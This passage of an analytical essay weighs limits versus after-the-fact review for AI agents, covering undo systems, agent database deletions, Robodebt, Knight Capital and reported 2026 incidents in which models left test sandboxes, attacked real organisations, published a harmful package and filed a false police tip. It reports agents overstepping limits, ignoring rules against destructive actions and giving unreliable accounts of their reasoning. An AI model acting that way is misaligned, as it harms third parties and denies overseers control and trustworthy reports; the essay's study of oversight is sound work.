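Better review justifies a higher cap, but the cap rises slowly. Undoing half of the harm justifies raising it by only £59. An office that undoes three quarters of the harm can raise the cap to £900, but abolishing the cap would increase its loss by a quarter, from 0.008 to 0.010. So even when review alone works better than a cap alone, adding a cap to review can still reduce the loss. Without an effective sanction, the cap becomes useless only when review undoes all of the harm.

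The best cap with review is the one the office would choose for an unreviewed agent whose drift was only *b*√(1 − *pr*). At *pr* = 0.75, an agent that overpays by £200 leaves the same loss in the corrected accounts as an unreviewed agent that overpays by £100. A manager who saw only those accounts might think the audit was a waste of money. If she cancelled it and kept the £900 cap, the loss would nearly quadruple, from 0.008 to 0.031. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) argues that an agent's authority should depend on its success rate before correction, because the corrected rate depends on both the agent's competence and the reviewer's diligence.

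If *r* is zero, then *pr* is zero whatever *p* is, and the best cap stays at 1 − *b*. Perfect detection therefore doesn't justify any extra discretion when nobody can undo the harm and sanctions have no effect. For example, an office that can't recover any overpayments has no reason to raise the cap above £800, even if its auditor spots each one immediately. The office might use what the auditor learns to replace the agent or set a different cap next year, but the model covers a single decision, which those later changes can't affect.

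### How much the thresholds depend on the cases

The figure of 0.27 is based on the assumption that every right grant between £0 and £1,000 is equally common. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) shows how much this matters with an example in which drift, in the notation used here, is 0.1 and the right grant is either £400 or £900, with equal probability. The best cap is £900, which halves the loss from 0.010 to 0.005. Review would have to undo half of the harm to match this cap, compared with only 13% for evenly spread grants and the same drift.

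In this example, allowing only two amounts, £400 and £900, would work better than a cap, because the agent would choose correctly every time. For a tenant who should get £400, the agent's preferred payment is £500, which is closer to £400 than to £900. The loss would be zero, so no imperfect review could do better. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, give conditions under which a single unbroken range of permitted actions is best, and show that they hold when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's.

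An office with a new kind of grant may have no idea how often each case will come up. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, study a principal in that position who judges each rule by its worst case. For *b* up to 1/2, they find that no fixed limit reduces the principal's loss below the *b*² lost under full discretion. The £800 cap shows why, since it has no effect on the grant to a tenant who should get £300 and achieves almost nothing if most tenants are like him.

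Choosing the limit at random helps a little. For *b* = 0.2, the best random rule that He and colleagues derive lowers the worst-case loss from 0.0400 to 0.0393. Review has the advantage of lowering the expected loss to (1 − *pr*)*b*² in every case, including the worst, if the auditor is as good with small grants as with large ones.

But uncertainty about the agent makes the cap more valuable. Suppose the office knows only that drift is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4. Average drift is still 0.2, but large errors do disproportionately more harm, so the loss without a cap doubles to 0.080. The best cap is now about £717, which reduces the loss to 0.044. Review alone would have to undo 46% of the harm to do as well, compared with 27% when the office knew that drift was 0.2.

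In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) consider an extreme case of this uncertainty, in which an AI that advises on medical treatment aims either to help the person relying on it or to do as much damage as possible. That person cannot tell which, but can choose what patient data the AI receives, and so what share of patients its advice can affect. If a quarter of patients need treatment, and the AI gets only one attribute, which identifies 1% of patients, it can cause wrong treatment for at most that 1%. The benefits office could similarly give a new agent one claim in a hundred, a limit that would work even if the office had no estimate of *b*.

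### What the model leaves out

The comparison so far assumes that review is free. If it costs *m* per grant, review alone beats the cap alone only when *m* is less than *b*²(*pr* − 4*b*/3). For *b* = 0.2 and *pr* = 0.5, that threshold is 0.0093, a little under a quarter of the harm from one overpayment. An office that pays a senior colleague to reread every small grant could easily spend more than that.

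Reviewing only some of the grants could save money, but errors may then spread. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple formula for this tradeoff, offered as a conceptual model rather than an estimate from data. Each unreviewed action does expected harm *h*, and the harm grows with the share of actions that go unreviewed, because later actions build on earlier mistakes. Suppose *h* is 80% of the cost of a review. If errors did not spread, any review would cost more than it saved. At the rate of spread used in the paper's examples, the best policy is to review about 92% of actions.

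The office could also pay for an audit before the agent acts, an option Halac and Yared add to the delegation model. If an audit is cheap enough, the best rule is a cap with an escape clause. The agent pays any amount up to the cap on its own authority, and when the cap is far too low for a case, it can request an audit and then pay the right amount. The agent can't pass off a £500 case as a £950 one, because the audit would expose it. Auditing every case is never the best rule in their model, however cheap audits are.

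The case for correction over a cap is stronger when the agent makes random mistakes than when it drifts steadily. Suppose the agent is as likely to underpay by £200 as to overpay by £200. The cap catches only the overpayments, so it saves about half as much as it does against steady drift, and review can match it by undoing about half as large a share of the harm. This holds only if the auditor finds underpayments too. A sanction achieves nothing if the agent can't tell which of its decisions are wrong.

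An agent that anticipates reversal can cancel out the correction entirely. Suppose the auditor finds every overpayment and the office undoes three quarters of the harm. Because harm is the square of the error, this halves a £200 overpayment to £100. An agent that foresees this can overpay by £400. The tenant then keeps £200 too much after the correction, as the agent wanted, and the office's loss returns to 0.040. Patty and Turner found more generally that expected review can worsen an expert's choices. A cap would at least limit how far the agent could inflate the larger grants.

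The model's most serious omission is the rare catastrophe, since no overpayment in it causes a harm greater than 0.04. Suppose instead that one mistaken grant in a thousand goes to a fraudster who uses it to empty the office's account, causing an irreversible harm of 100, and that the office can fully repair the other 999 mistakes. Then 99.9% of the agent's mistakes are reversible, but they account for only about 40 of the total harm of 140, so *r* is only 0.29. If the office counted reversible actions, it would greatly overestimate what review could achieve. A cap on the size of grants might not help, since the fraudster may ask for only £50. The office would need a limit on what a payment can give access to.

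## Can what an AI agent does be undone?

In the model above, *r* is the share of harm that correction can still repair. When *r* is zero, even perfect detection justifies no extra discretion for an agent that doesn't respond to sanctions. In the model *r* was an assumed value, but for a real AI agent it depends on what kind of harm the agent does and on who has kept a copy of what was there before.

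### Why some acts are permanent

In the simplest case, an action can't be undone because no copy remains. If the benefits office's AI agent deletes a claimant's file and its only backup, the information is lost. With a second backup in another building, the office could restore the file with little trouble.

Other acts become permanent because people rely on them. Suppose the agent wrongly writes to a landlord that the office will stop paying a tenant's rent, and the landlord signs a contract with somebody else. The office can withdraw the letter, but it can't cancel the contract.

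Disclosure can't be undone once someone has read the information, even if nobody acts on it. If the agent emails a woman's new address to the ex-husband she is hiding from, deleting the message from both mailboxes won't make him forget it. Physical harm can't be undone either. Back pay won't cure a tenant who falls ill from sleeping rough in January after the agent stopped his benefit.

The last kind is easy to miss because each act looks harmless. Suppose the agent records four-weekly pay as monthly pay for 300 tenants. On the first day, a clerk could correct every entry within a few hours. Six months later, the office has used those entries to calculate discounts, send debt letters and plan next year's budget. The office could restore the old database, but that would also erase six months of correct work.

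*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring things exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Deleting a backup fails the first condition, and disclosing information fails the third, however good the backups are.

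The tests also covered files that someone else had worked on after the agent changed them. Restoring the whole file from a saved copy removed the agent's edit but erased the other person's later work every time. A method that merges versions kept the later work if it was in a different paragraph from the agent's edit. If both had edited the same line, the method left the file unchanged for a person to sort out. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added since. The database then looked the same as it had before the agent acted, so a check that compared only those two states would not have detected the lost row.

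When exact restoration is impossible, compensation may still repair part of the harm, and that partial repair counts towards *r*. For example, the office can recover an overpayment in instalments, though this takes up staff time and part of the tenant's budget.

### GoEx and the case for checking afterwards

Engineers have made their own argument for reviewing agents after they act. When Patil, Zhang and colleagues wrote *GOEX* (2024), a person usually checked a language model's proposed code or command before it ran. They argue that running it and checking the result is often much easier, because code is notoriously hard to understand. A user who can't read the program that posts a message to Slack, a workplace chat service, can still see whether the right message went to the right person. The paper describes software that sits between the model and the services it uses, and carries out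 the model's actions in a way that a person can reverse.

They admit that checking the result isn't always better than checking the process. It is probably better to taste a cake than to check its recipe, but with an audit report it may be better to check how the auditor produced it. Many benefits decisions are more like the audit report, because no one can tell whether a payment should be £412 or £367 without reading the payslips.

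GoEx has several ways of undoing an action, depending on what the agent is working with. For requests to an online service, it works roughly as follows:

1. GoEx looks in a table of known pairs, each matching an action with the action that reverses it.
2. If the table has no match, GoEx prompts the language model to write a reversal.
3. GoEx records whether the reversal worked, so that next time the answer is in the table.

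Patil and colleagues describe this as allowing the model "to be wrong at most once". Even one failure may be too many if it deletes something valuable, and they recognise that a reversal written by a model isn't guaranteed to work. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the actions listed there. They also have to get the details of each reversal right. For example, "delete message" doesn't properly reverse "send message" if the delete command also takes the number of messages to delete as an input.

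For databases, the user can choose between two methods. The model can write a reversing command, which GoEx first tests on a small mock database, or GoEx can use the database's own transactions, which keep changes provisional until the user commits them or rolls them back. Transactions are reliable but slower, and other users may have to wait for them to finish. They are also not really review after the fact in the sense used here, since nothing becomes final until the user approves it.

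To undo changes to files, GoEx can use Git, which stores earlier versions of a project but tracks only the folder where someone set it up. Saving a version after every action would take a lot of memory and computing power, so Patil and colleagues suggest grouping actions and saving a checkpoint after each group. The user can return to a checkpoint, but not necessarily to any moment between two of them.

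Whether an agent's action can be undone depends on how much control the user has over the system. A database administrator can restore the database, but an ordinary Gmail user has only the options Google provides. GoEx could save a copy of an email before deleting it, but nobody can unsend an email after a short grace period.

When an action can't be undone, Patil and colleagues rely on "damage confinement", which means restricting what the agent can reach. A user might let the agent read email but not send it. GoEx also gives the agent login details only for the service named in the user's request, so a request to send a Slack message does not give it access to the user's bank account. However, GoEx finds the service by searching for its name in the request, so a Slack message that mentioned the bank in passing could presumably give the agent access to the account. The paper argues for checking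 actions afterwards, but it still depends on limits set in advance when undo is unavailable. It describes a design and gives no figures for how often undo works.

### What later systems have added

Later systems can undo longer chains of work. According to *POLAR* (2026), a system called SagaLLM plans a compensating action for each step of a task in advance and, if the task fails, runs those actions in reverse order. Another system, STRATUS, which repairs faults in cloud computing services, keeps a stack of the actions it has taken and reverses them if they have not helped, as judged by a measure of severity. The blogger miclchen adds in the essay *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?* that STRATUS refuses a destructive action if there is no way to recover from it, and makes the agent find another way or ask a person.

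Engineers must also keep the agent's memory consistent with the outside world. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always cut an agent's record of its work back to an earlier point, but can only partly reverse the agent's effects on the outside world. A mismatch is dangerous. If the benefits office restores its agent to a point before it paid a tenant, the agent has no record of the payment and may pay him again. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the agent's record and its working environment together, and adds a note of what went wrong on the previous attempt.

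Some newer tools let a user inspect changes before they take effect. Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Ef*, present a command that runs another program, collects its file changes in a temporary folder, and lists them for the user to apply or discard. They designed it to guard against accidents, not programs that try to evade it. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe a system that goes further, holding back outgoing messages until it has checked the whole task, but they promise true rollback only for local data.

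None of this has removed the limit that Patil and colleagues encountered. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares several recovery systems and concludes that, once an effect has left the user's own machines, they all depend on what the outside provider allows. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that when several agents work at once, reversing one agent's actions may disturb another's. Rollback also remains rare in research. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some form of it in only 27 of 435 works, and the rarest form was reversing an effect on the outside world.

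### How often agents do something irreversible

The best evidence on what agents do in practice is still a study Anthropic published in February 2026, the source of the figure quoted earlier that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. The researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) from the service other companies use to build on Claude, then had Claude classify each one.

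Claude estimated that 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and that 73% had a human involved in some way. The figures for human involvement are probably too high. The researchers checked Claude's judgements and found that it sometimes reported a human where there was none, but was nearly always right when it reported no human. Human involvement was lower in more complex tasks, falling from 87% of calls in the simplest tasks to 67% in complex ones.

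The most reassuring figure, that 0.8% of calls were irreversible, needs the most careful reading because the study judged calls one at a time and could not follow whole tasks. It would have missed the 300 payslip entries, each reversible on its own. A small share of irreversible calls can also affect a large share of tasks. If a task took 100 calls and the irreversible ones were spread evenly, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. Irreversible calls are probably concentrated in certain jobs, which would make the real figure lower, but nobody could calculate it from single calls.

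Software engineering made up nearly half of the sample, and programmers have unusually good ways to undo changes. The sampling method gives their work extra weight, because an agent that edits a file a hundred times counts a hundred times as much as one that sends a single letter. The data also come from one company and end in early 2026. Anthropic could not tell real actions from tests, which may explain some of the riskiest groups of calls, such as those about moving containers of metallic sodium in laboratories.

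Waghmare and Sufi looked instead at what agents' tools are able to do. They classified 536 tools from 20 widely available collections.

| Class | What recovery takes | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, because the tool changes nothing | 333 |
| Restorable | Putting back a saved earlier state | 31 |
| Compensable | A known further step at a limited cost | 18 |
| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 |
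| Irreversible | Not possible | 115 |

Of the 203 tools that change anything, 57% fall in the last class. These labels are drafts prepared with AI help, and they are unreliable. When Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, only 75 of the 148 reviewed ratings matched the draft. Another 67 were higher and six were lower, so the draft may understate the problem. The two studies can both be right, because agents spend most of their time reading and editing, while many also have tools that could do permanent damage.

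This matters more as people stop approving each step. As described earlier, experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent approve fewer steps beforehand and interrupt more often, but interrupting the agent doesn't undo what it has already done. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), then because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Supervising by interruption is sensible for code, which a programmer can test before releasing it, but it would be a poor way to supervise an agent that sends letters to landlords.

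### The deletions of 2026

Several companies and developers lost data this year in ways that an average of 0.8% barely reflects. In April, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, in about nine seconds. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a problem with its login details. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume that held the live data. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, said the agent had ignored an explicit rule against destructive or irreversible actions without permission, according to Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*.

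Whether the deletion could happen depended on permissions. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, gives the account of Railway, the company that hosted the database. The agent had found an access token, which works like a password for programs, on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project or environment. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used an older route that deleted the volume immediately.

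Railway could recover the data because it kept emergency copies at another site. The deletion had made PocketOS's own backups look unavailable, and Crane believed that three months of bookings were gone. Railway restored everything within 30 minutes of its chief executive hearing about the problem, but the disruption had lasted 30 hours by Crane's count, and the rental firms could not get that time back. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the route that the agent used.

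PocketOS was lucky in what the agent deleted. In the forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, by docrocket-mad, another Railway customer later asked for the same rescue after a command run within a business database had emptied it. The reply was that Railway protects against the loss of a whole volume but can't reverse a command within a database unless the customer has set up backups. Nobody in the thread says that an AI agent ran the command, but the exchange shows that when two deletions look alike to a business owner, one may be recoverable and the other not.

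The second large loss is known only from one developer's account. In a Reddit post that has since disappeared, he said that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, as TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported in September. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) gives the details. The developer had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. But 614 folders in the test area were pointers to the live files, and when the agent cleared the test area, it followed them and deleted the originals. Git's list of files survived, but the stored contents did not, so the developer could see the names of thousands of files that he could no longer open.

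It is unclear whether he ever recovered them from elsewhere. The agent had been told not to touch the live files, but its permissions didn't prevent it from doing so, and it could also access the local backup. A classifier given only that one action might well have labeled it harmless, because it would probably have looked like an agent cleaning up its own temporary copies.

In October, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent with access to a production company's server had deleted the final cut of an entire season of *The Challenge Sverige*. The broadcaster, TV4, disputes this. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, quotes its programme director as blaming human error and not an agent that acted independently, which doesn't rule out AI involvement. Nobody disputes that the backup failed and the finished episodes are lost.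 The raw footage survives, but the company has to re-edit the whole season, which has pushed the premiere from November into next year. With a working backup, the company could have restored the episodes with little delay, whether a person or an agent deleted them.

Sometimes a backup saves only part of the data, as happened in July when Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and wiped it (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*). Attempts to undo a mistake can also make it worse. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that tried to undo an earlier error by wiping what it took for a temporary backup but was actually a developer's home directory. This is a reason to be cautious about letting a model write its own reversals, as GoEx sometimes does.

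These cases came to light because they were dramatic, so they can't show how common such losses are. Backups helped when they worked and the agent couldn't reach them, which suggests that *r* depends on both conditions when an agent works with data.

### Officials do irreversible things too

A fair objection is that none of this is special to AI. A planning officer who lets a developer demolish an old theatre can't bring it back, yet legislatures still give planning officers discretion. People also delete databases. In 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, cleared a data folder during a repair and noticed the problem a second or two later. Tokar (2026) recounts in *A Backup You Haven't Restored Is Just a Hypothesis* that several of the company's backup systems were unusable, and that it recovered using a copy made six hours earlier for a test system.

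The objection is right about single acts. A deleted file is just as gone if a person deleted it as if an AI agent did, and the GitLab engineer's quick reaction didn't save the database. Step 2 of the argument under test, that AI agents make harm harder to undo, is therefore too broad. An agent can even make some harm easier to undo, because software can save a copy before each step and keep a full record of what the agent did, which nobody could do for a caseworker's telephone calls.

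But officials are weaker evidence for relying on review than they seem, because they often face limits before they act. A planning officer normally has to publish an application and hear objections before any work starts, and Congress attached extra rulemaking requirements to most of the laws that Epstein and O'Halloran studied. Officials and professionals who can freely make permanent decisions, as surgeons can, usually have a career to lose. So people do trust others with irreversible decisions, but they seldom rely on correction alone.

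Abdelwahab also suggests that a person who realises he has made a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to carry on and may make things worse. The wiped home directory fits that description, but the case of the 48,000 files does not, because the agent told the developer to stop and read its message since it had broken something. Railway also had an interest in stressing the agent's behaviour, because its own system had carried out the deletion immediately.

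The difference in numbers is harder to dispute. As miclchen notes, people make mistakes one at a time and often catch themselves partway, whereas an agent can make a hundred in a minute. This matters little for a deletion, which takes one command, but it matters a great deal for letters and payments. In the earlier example, a caseworker made about ten mistakes between quarterly audits and an AI agent made about 5,200. If each mistake produced a wrong letter to a landlord, the office could correct the caseworker's ten in a morning of phone calls. Each of the agent's letters would be no harder to correct, but many of the landlords would have found new tenants by the time the office had worked through all 5,200.

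## Will reviewers notice the harm in time and understand it?

When an office relies on review, the agent goes on making mistakes until somebody finds them. A simple formula gives the number:

errors before discovery = decisions per day × error rate × days of detection lag.

In another invented example, a caseworker who makes 20 decisions a day and gets 2% of them wrong will make 24 errors in 60 days. An AI agent that makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 0.5% of them wrong is four times as accurate, but it will make 3,000 errors in the same time. To keep the number down to 24, the office would have to catch the problem in a little under 12 hours, assuming the agent works round the clock.

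This comparison is unfair to the AI agent, because one caseworker can't do all its work. The office would need 500 of them.

| Who decides | Decisions a day | Error rate | Errors a day | Errors in 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One caseworker | 20 | 2% | 0.4 | 24 |
| 500 caseworkers | 10,000 | 2% | 200 | 12,000 |
| One AI agent | 10,000 | 0.5% | 50 | 3,000 |

The agent makes a quarter as many errors per day as the staff it replaces, so a high volume of decisions isn't in itself a reason to expect review to fail.

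The 12-hour figure matters more when the agent does work that nobody did before, such as rechecking every old claim, or when it suddenly gets worse. If an update raises its error rate overnight from 0.5% to 20%, the agent will make 2,000 errors a day and pass the caseworkers' 60-day total in six days. Five hundred caseworkers are very unlikely to become ten times worse on the same night.

The detection lag includes the time it takes somebody to look at the evidence, recognise the mistake and tell a person who can stop it. A delay at any of these steps lets the errors continue.

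### Copies that make the same mistake

An AI agent that handles thousands of claims is many copies of one model with the same instructions. A gap in the model's training can therefore affect every claim of a certain type, whereas human caseworkers don't all make the same mistakes.

Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 daily claims come from people on four-weekly pay, one for each caseworker, and that each caseworker has a 10% chance of misunderstanding how such pay works. About 50 of these claims will go wrong each day, and the number will almost always be between 30 and 70. If the AI agent has the same 10% chance of misunderstanding, it has a 90% chance of getting all 500 claims right and a 10% chance of getting them all wrong.

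The average is 50 errors a day for both the caseworkers and the agent, but the agent's bad case is much worse. An appeals team that can correct 100 errors a day will easily keep up with the caseworkers. If the agent has misunderstood, the backlog will grow by 400 errors a day and reach 24,000 after 60 days.

On the other hand, an auditor should find the agent's mistake sooner. A random sample of 100 files has a 39% chance of including at least one of the caseworkers' 50 errors, but a 99% chance of including at least one of the agent's 500. The sample would contain about five of the agent's errors on average, all alike, which makes the cause easier to guess. The office could then correct one instruction for all future claims and search its database for everyone on four-weekly pay. With caseworkers, the office would first have to work out which 50 needed retraining.

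Real copies are less uniform than this, because chance plays some part in what a model does. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran the same cybersecurity exercise 43 times this year with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. Behaviour that appears in about a fifth of runs is common enough to do a lot of harm when thousands of copies are at work, but a reviewer who tried the model five times would have about a 31% chance of never seeing it.

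### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Trading firms had trouble with fast automated mistakes long before anyone sold AI agents. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million because of an error that lasted about 45 minutes, which is roughly $10 million for each minute of the error.

The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, investigated. Its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, explains that a technician had copied new trading software to only seven of Knight's eight servers. Old code on the eighth server kept sending orders to the market after buying or selling everything the customers wanted. Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

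Knight's staff had a chance to prevent this. In the hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that named the faulty code. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Senior staff noticed large positions building up in one account when the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits, depended entirely on people watching it, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

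People saw the harm almost at once but could not stop it, because they didn't know what was causing it. The account combined positions from several sources, which made the fault hard to trace. While trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, and those servers then began to make the same mistake as the eighth. The firm had no clear instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

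Knight had also learned too little from an earlier mistake. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise. It fixed that problem but didn't look broadly at whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC criticised it for trying only to prevent the same problem from recurring.

### Robodebt and the complaints that went nowhere

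Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for years and harmed far more people. From 2015 the government used it to recover supposed overpayments of welfare, mostly without human involvement. The system took a person's income from tax records and averaged it over fortnights, according to *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), a judge's speech on the findings of the official inquiry. If the average didn't match what the person had reported and the person couldn't explain why, the department assumed it had overpaid them, demanded the money back and added a 10% fee.

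A student might earn $1,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, and report this correctly. Averaged over the year, that is $500 a fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden $500 in each of the 13 fortnights without work. The warehouse worker's trouble with four-weekly pay is similar.

Before Robodebt, compliance officers checked the files with the largest discrepancies by hand and often asked the employer for more information. Robodebt dropped this check and left people to disprove their debts. It wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

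Many people noticed that something was wrong. The department's lawyers advised in December 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law. Between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal that heard welfare appeals questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 decisions, and in about 114 accepted it in the circumstances. One tribunal member, Professor Carney, ruled in March 2017 that the method itself was unlawful.

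But the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, and the department neither appealed against them nor mentioned them in later cases. One reason given in a 2018 recommendation against an appeal was that it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". Nobody told the head of the department about the rulings. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official in charge of welfare payment appeals admitted to the inquiry that she had never read the 2017 ruling. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also investigated in 2017, but a watchdog later found that a deputy secretary had misled that investigation, according to the Canberra Daily. The Federal Court ruled against the scheme in 2019, and the government ended it in June 2020, more than three years after Carney's decision.

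Australia had what McCubbins and Schwartz call a fire alarm, since people who thought they owed nothing could appeal. The tribunal often agreed with them, but each decision dealt with one person's debt and left the method in use for everybody else. Even if all 545 decisions on averaging concerned different victims of Robodebt, only about one victim in 700 would have received one.

Robodebt used a fixed formula, not an AI agent, and some of the people who knew about the problem preferred to keep it quiet, which a better detector would not have fixed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important rulings of this kind, that independent experts be able to examine the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, and that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit them. The new tribunal also has to report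 systemic problems to ministers. Kyrou would like to think that under these arrangements the tribunal would have acted by March 2017, but the scheme's online platform would already have been running for six months.

### Anthropic's incident reports of 2026

AI companies have recently begun publishing how long harm caused by their models went unnoticed. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic started checking whether its Claude models had done anything similar.

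Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that by the next day, a search of 141,006 test runs had turned up three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The models had been doing security exercises in which they had to break into a simulated network to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that supplied the tests.

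Anthropic took about a day to find the incidents once it started looking, but the earliest dated from April. It had kept the transcripts, the records of what the models wrote and did, for about three months without discovering the incidents in them. It started looking because of another company's disclosure, not a routine audit.

The victims hadn't raised the alarm either. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything. This is a problem for fire alarm oversight because a company, unlike a tenant whose benefit stops, may not know that someone has copied its data.

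One part of the harm ended much sooner. Claude Mythos 5 had published a harmful package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. PyPI could act quickly because it checks for harmful packages regardless of who made them. Anthropic still didn't learn what its model had done until the July review.

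That review missed a fourth incident, from January. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic came across another set of tests with internet access. These included the missed incident, which had gone undiscovered for about seven months. Anthropic explained in September that it had relied on an AI-led search in July because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

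Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again, which involved only seven runs in total, and no others as severe. Anthropic lists testing and training among the sources of these transcripts, but not customers' use, so the search is weak evidence about agents working for the public.

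Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of less serious unintended action, some of them on US government websites. They include submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around a restriction to reach data. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

The best-known case is a false tip to the police in Philadelphia. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when, on 18 July, it filled in a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic notified the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Anthropic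 did not know about the tip for more than two months, according to reports collected in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026), though the tip doesn't seem to have diverted police resources. The police had received it in July, but people send false tips too, so they could not have known from its arrival alone that an AI model had written it.

At 50 errors a day, the benefits office's agent would make 4,050 errors in 81 days and about 10,500 in seven months. Anthropic's lags may be longer than is normal for released models, because the models in the security tests ran without the monitoring that the company usually applies after release. But these lags come only from incidents that someone eventually found, and nobody knows how many others there are or how long they have lasted.

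### Does the record explain the act?

An office can repay a tenant without knowing why its agent cut his benefit, but it needs the reason to work out who else has lost money and what to change. If the agent records the cause as an illegible payslip when it actually mishandled four-weekly pay, the office may buy a better scanner and go on underpaying people.

A log lists what an agent did, such as the files it opened and the payments it made. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, but Anthropic's experience is a reason not to take that reasoning at face value as an explanation of their actions. In July the company said that its models had attacked real systems because they mistook the systems for part of an exercise, as the models' own notes suggested. In September it withdrew this explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed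 "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Anthropic changed its mind partly because it could replay the incidents. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from particular points in its transcript and altered the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but didn't change its actions much. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If a mistaken belief had been the main cause, weakening that belief should have changed its actions more.

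Replay also cast doubt on some apparently good behaviour. One research model had stopped its attack after concluding that its target was real, and in July Anthropic had called this the behaviour it most wanted to see. But in most reruns the model continued the attack, so its restraint may have been luck. An office that kept an agent because of one good decision could also mistake luck for good judgment.

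Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. Replaying the case suggested a possible remedy, because the model went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

A tribunal can ask a caseworker why she refused a claim in March, but it can't rerun her decision with a different payslip, as reviewers can with an AI agent's. People also give convenient reasons for what they have done, so it isn't obvious that an AI agent's conduct is harder to explain than a person's.

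Still, the reruns took place in a simulation, and Anthropic is cautious about applying such results to the real world. Questioning the models afterwards was not very reliable either. Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers, and it admitted possible harm more readily when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its replies. Studies of the models' internal activity gave only weak evidence. In the end, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause for the biased reasoning it had found.

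Reviewers may also have less written reasoning to work with in future. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

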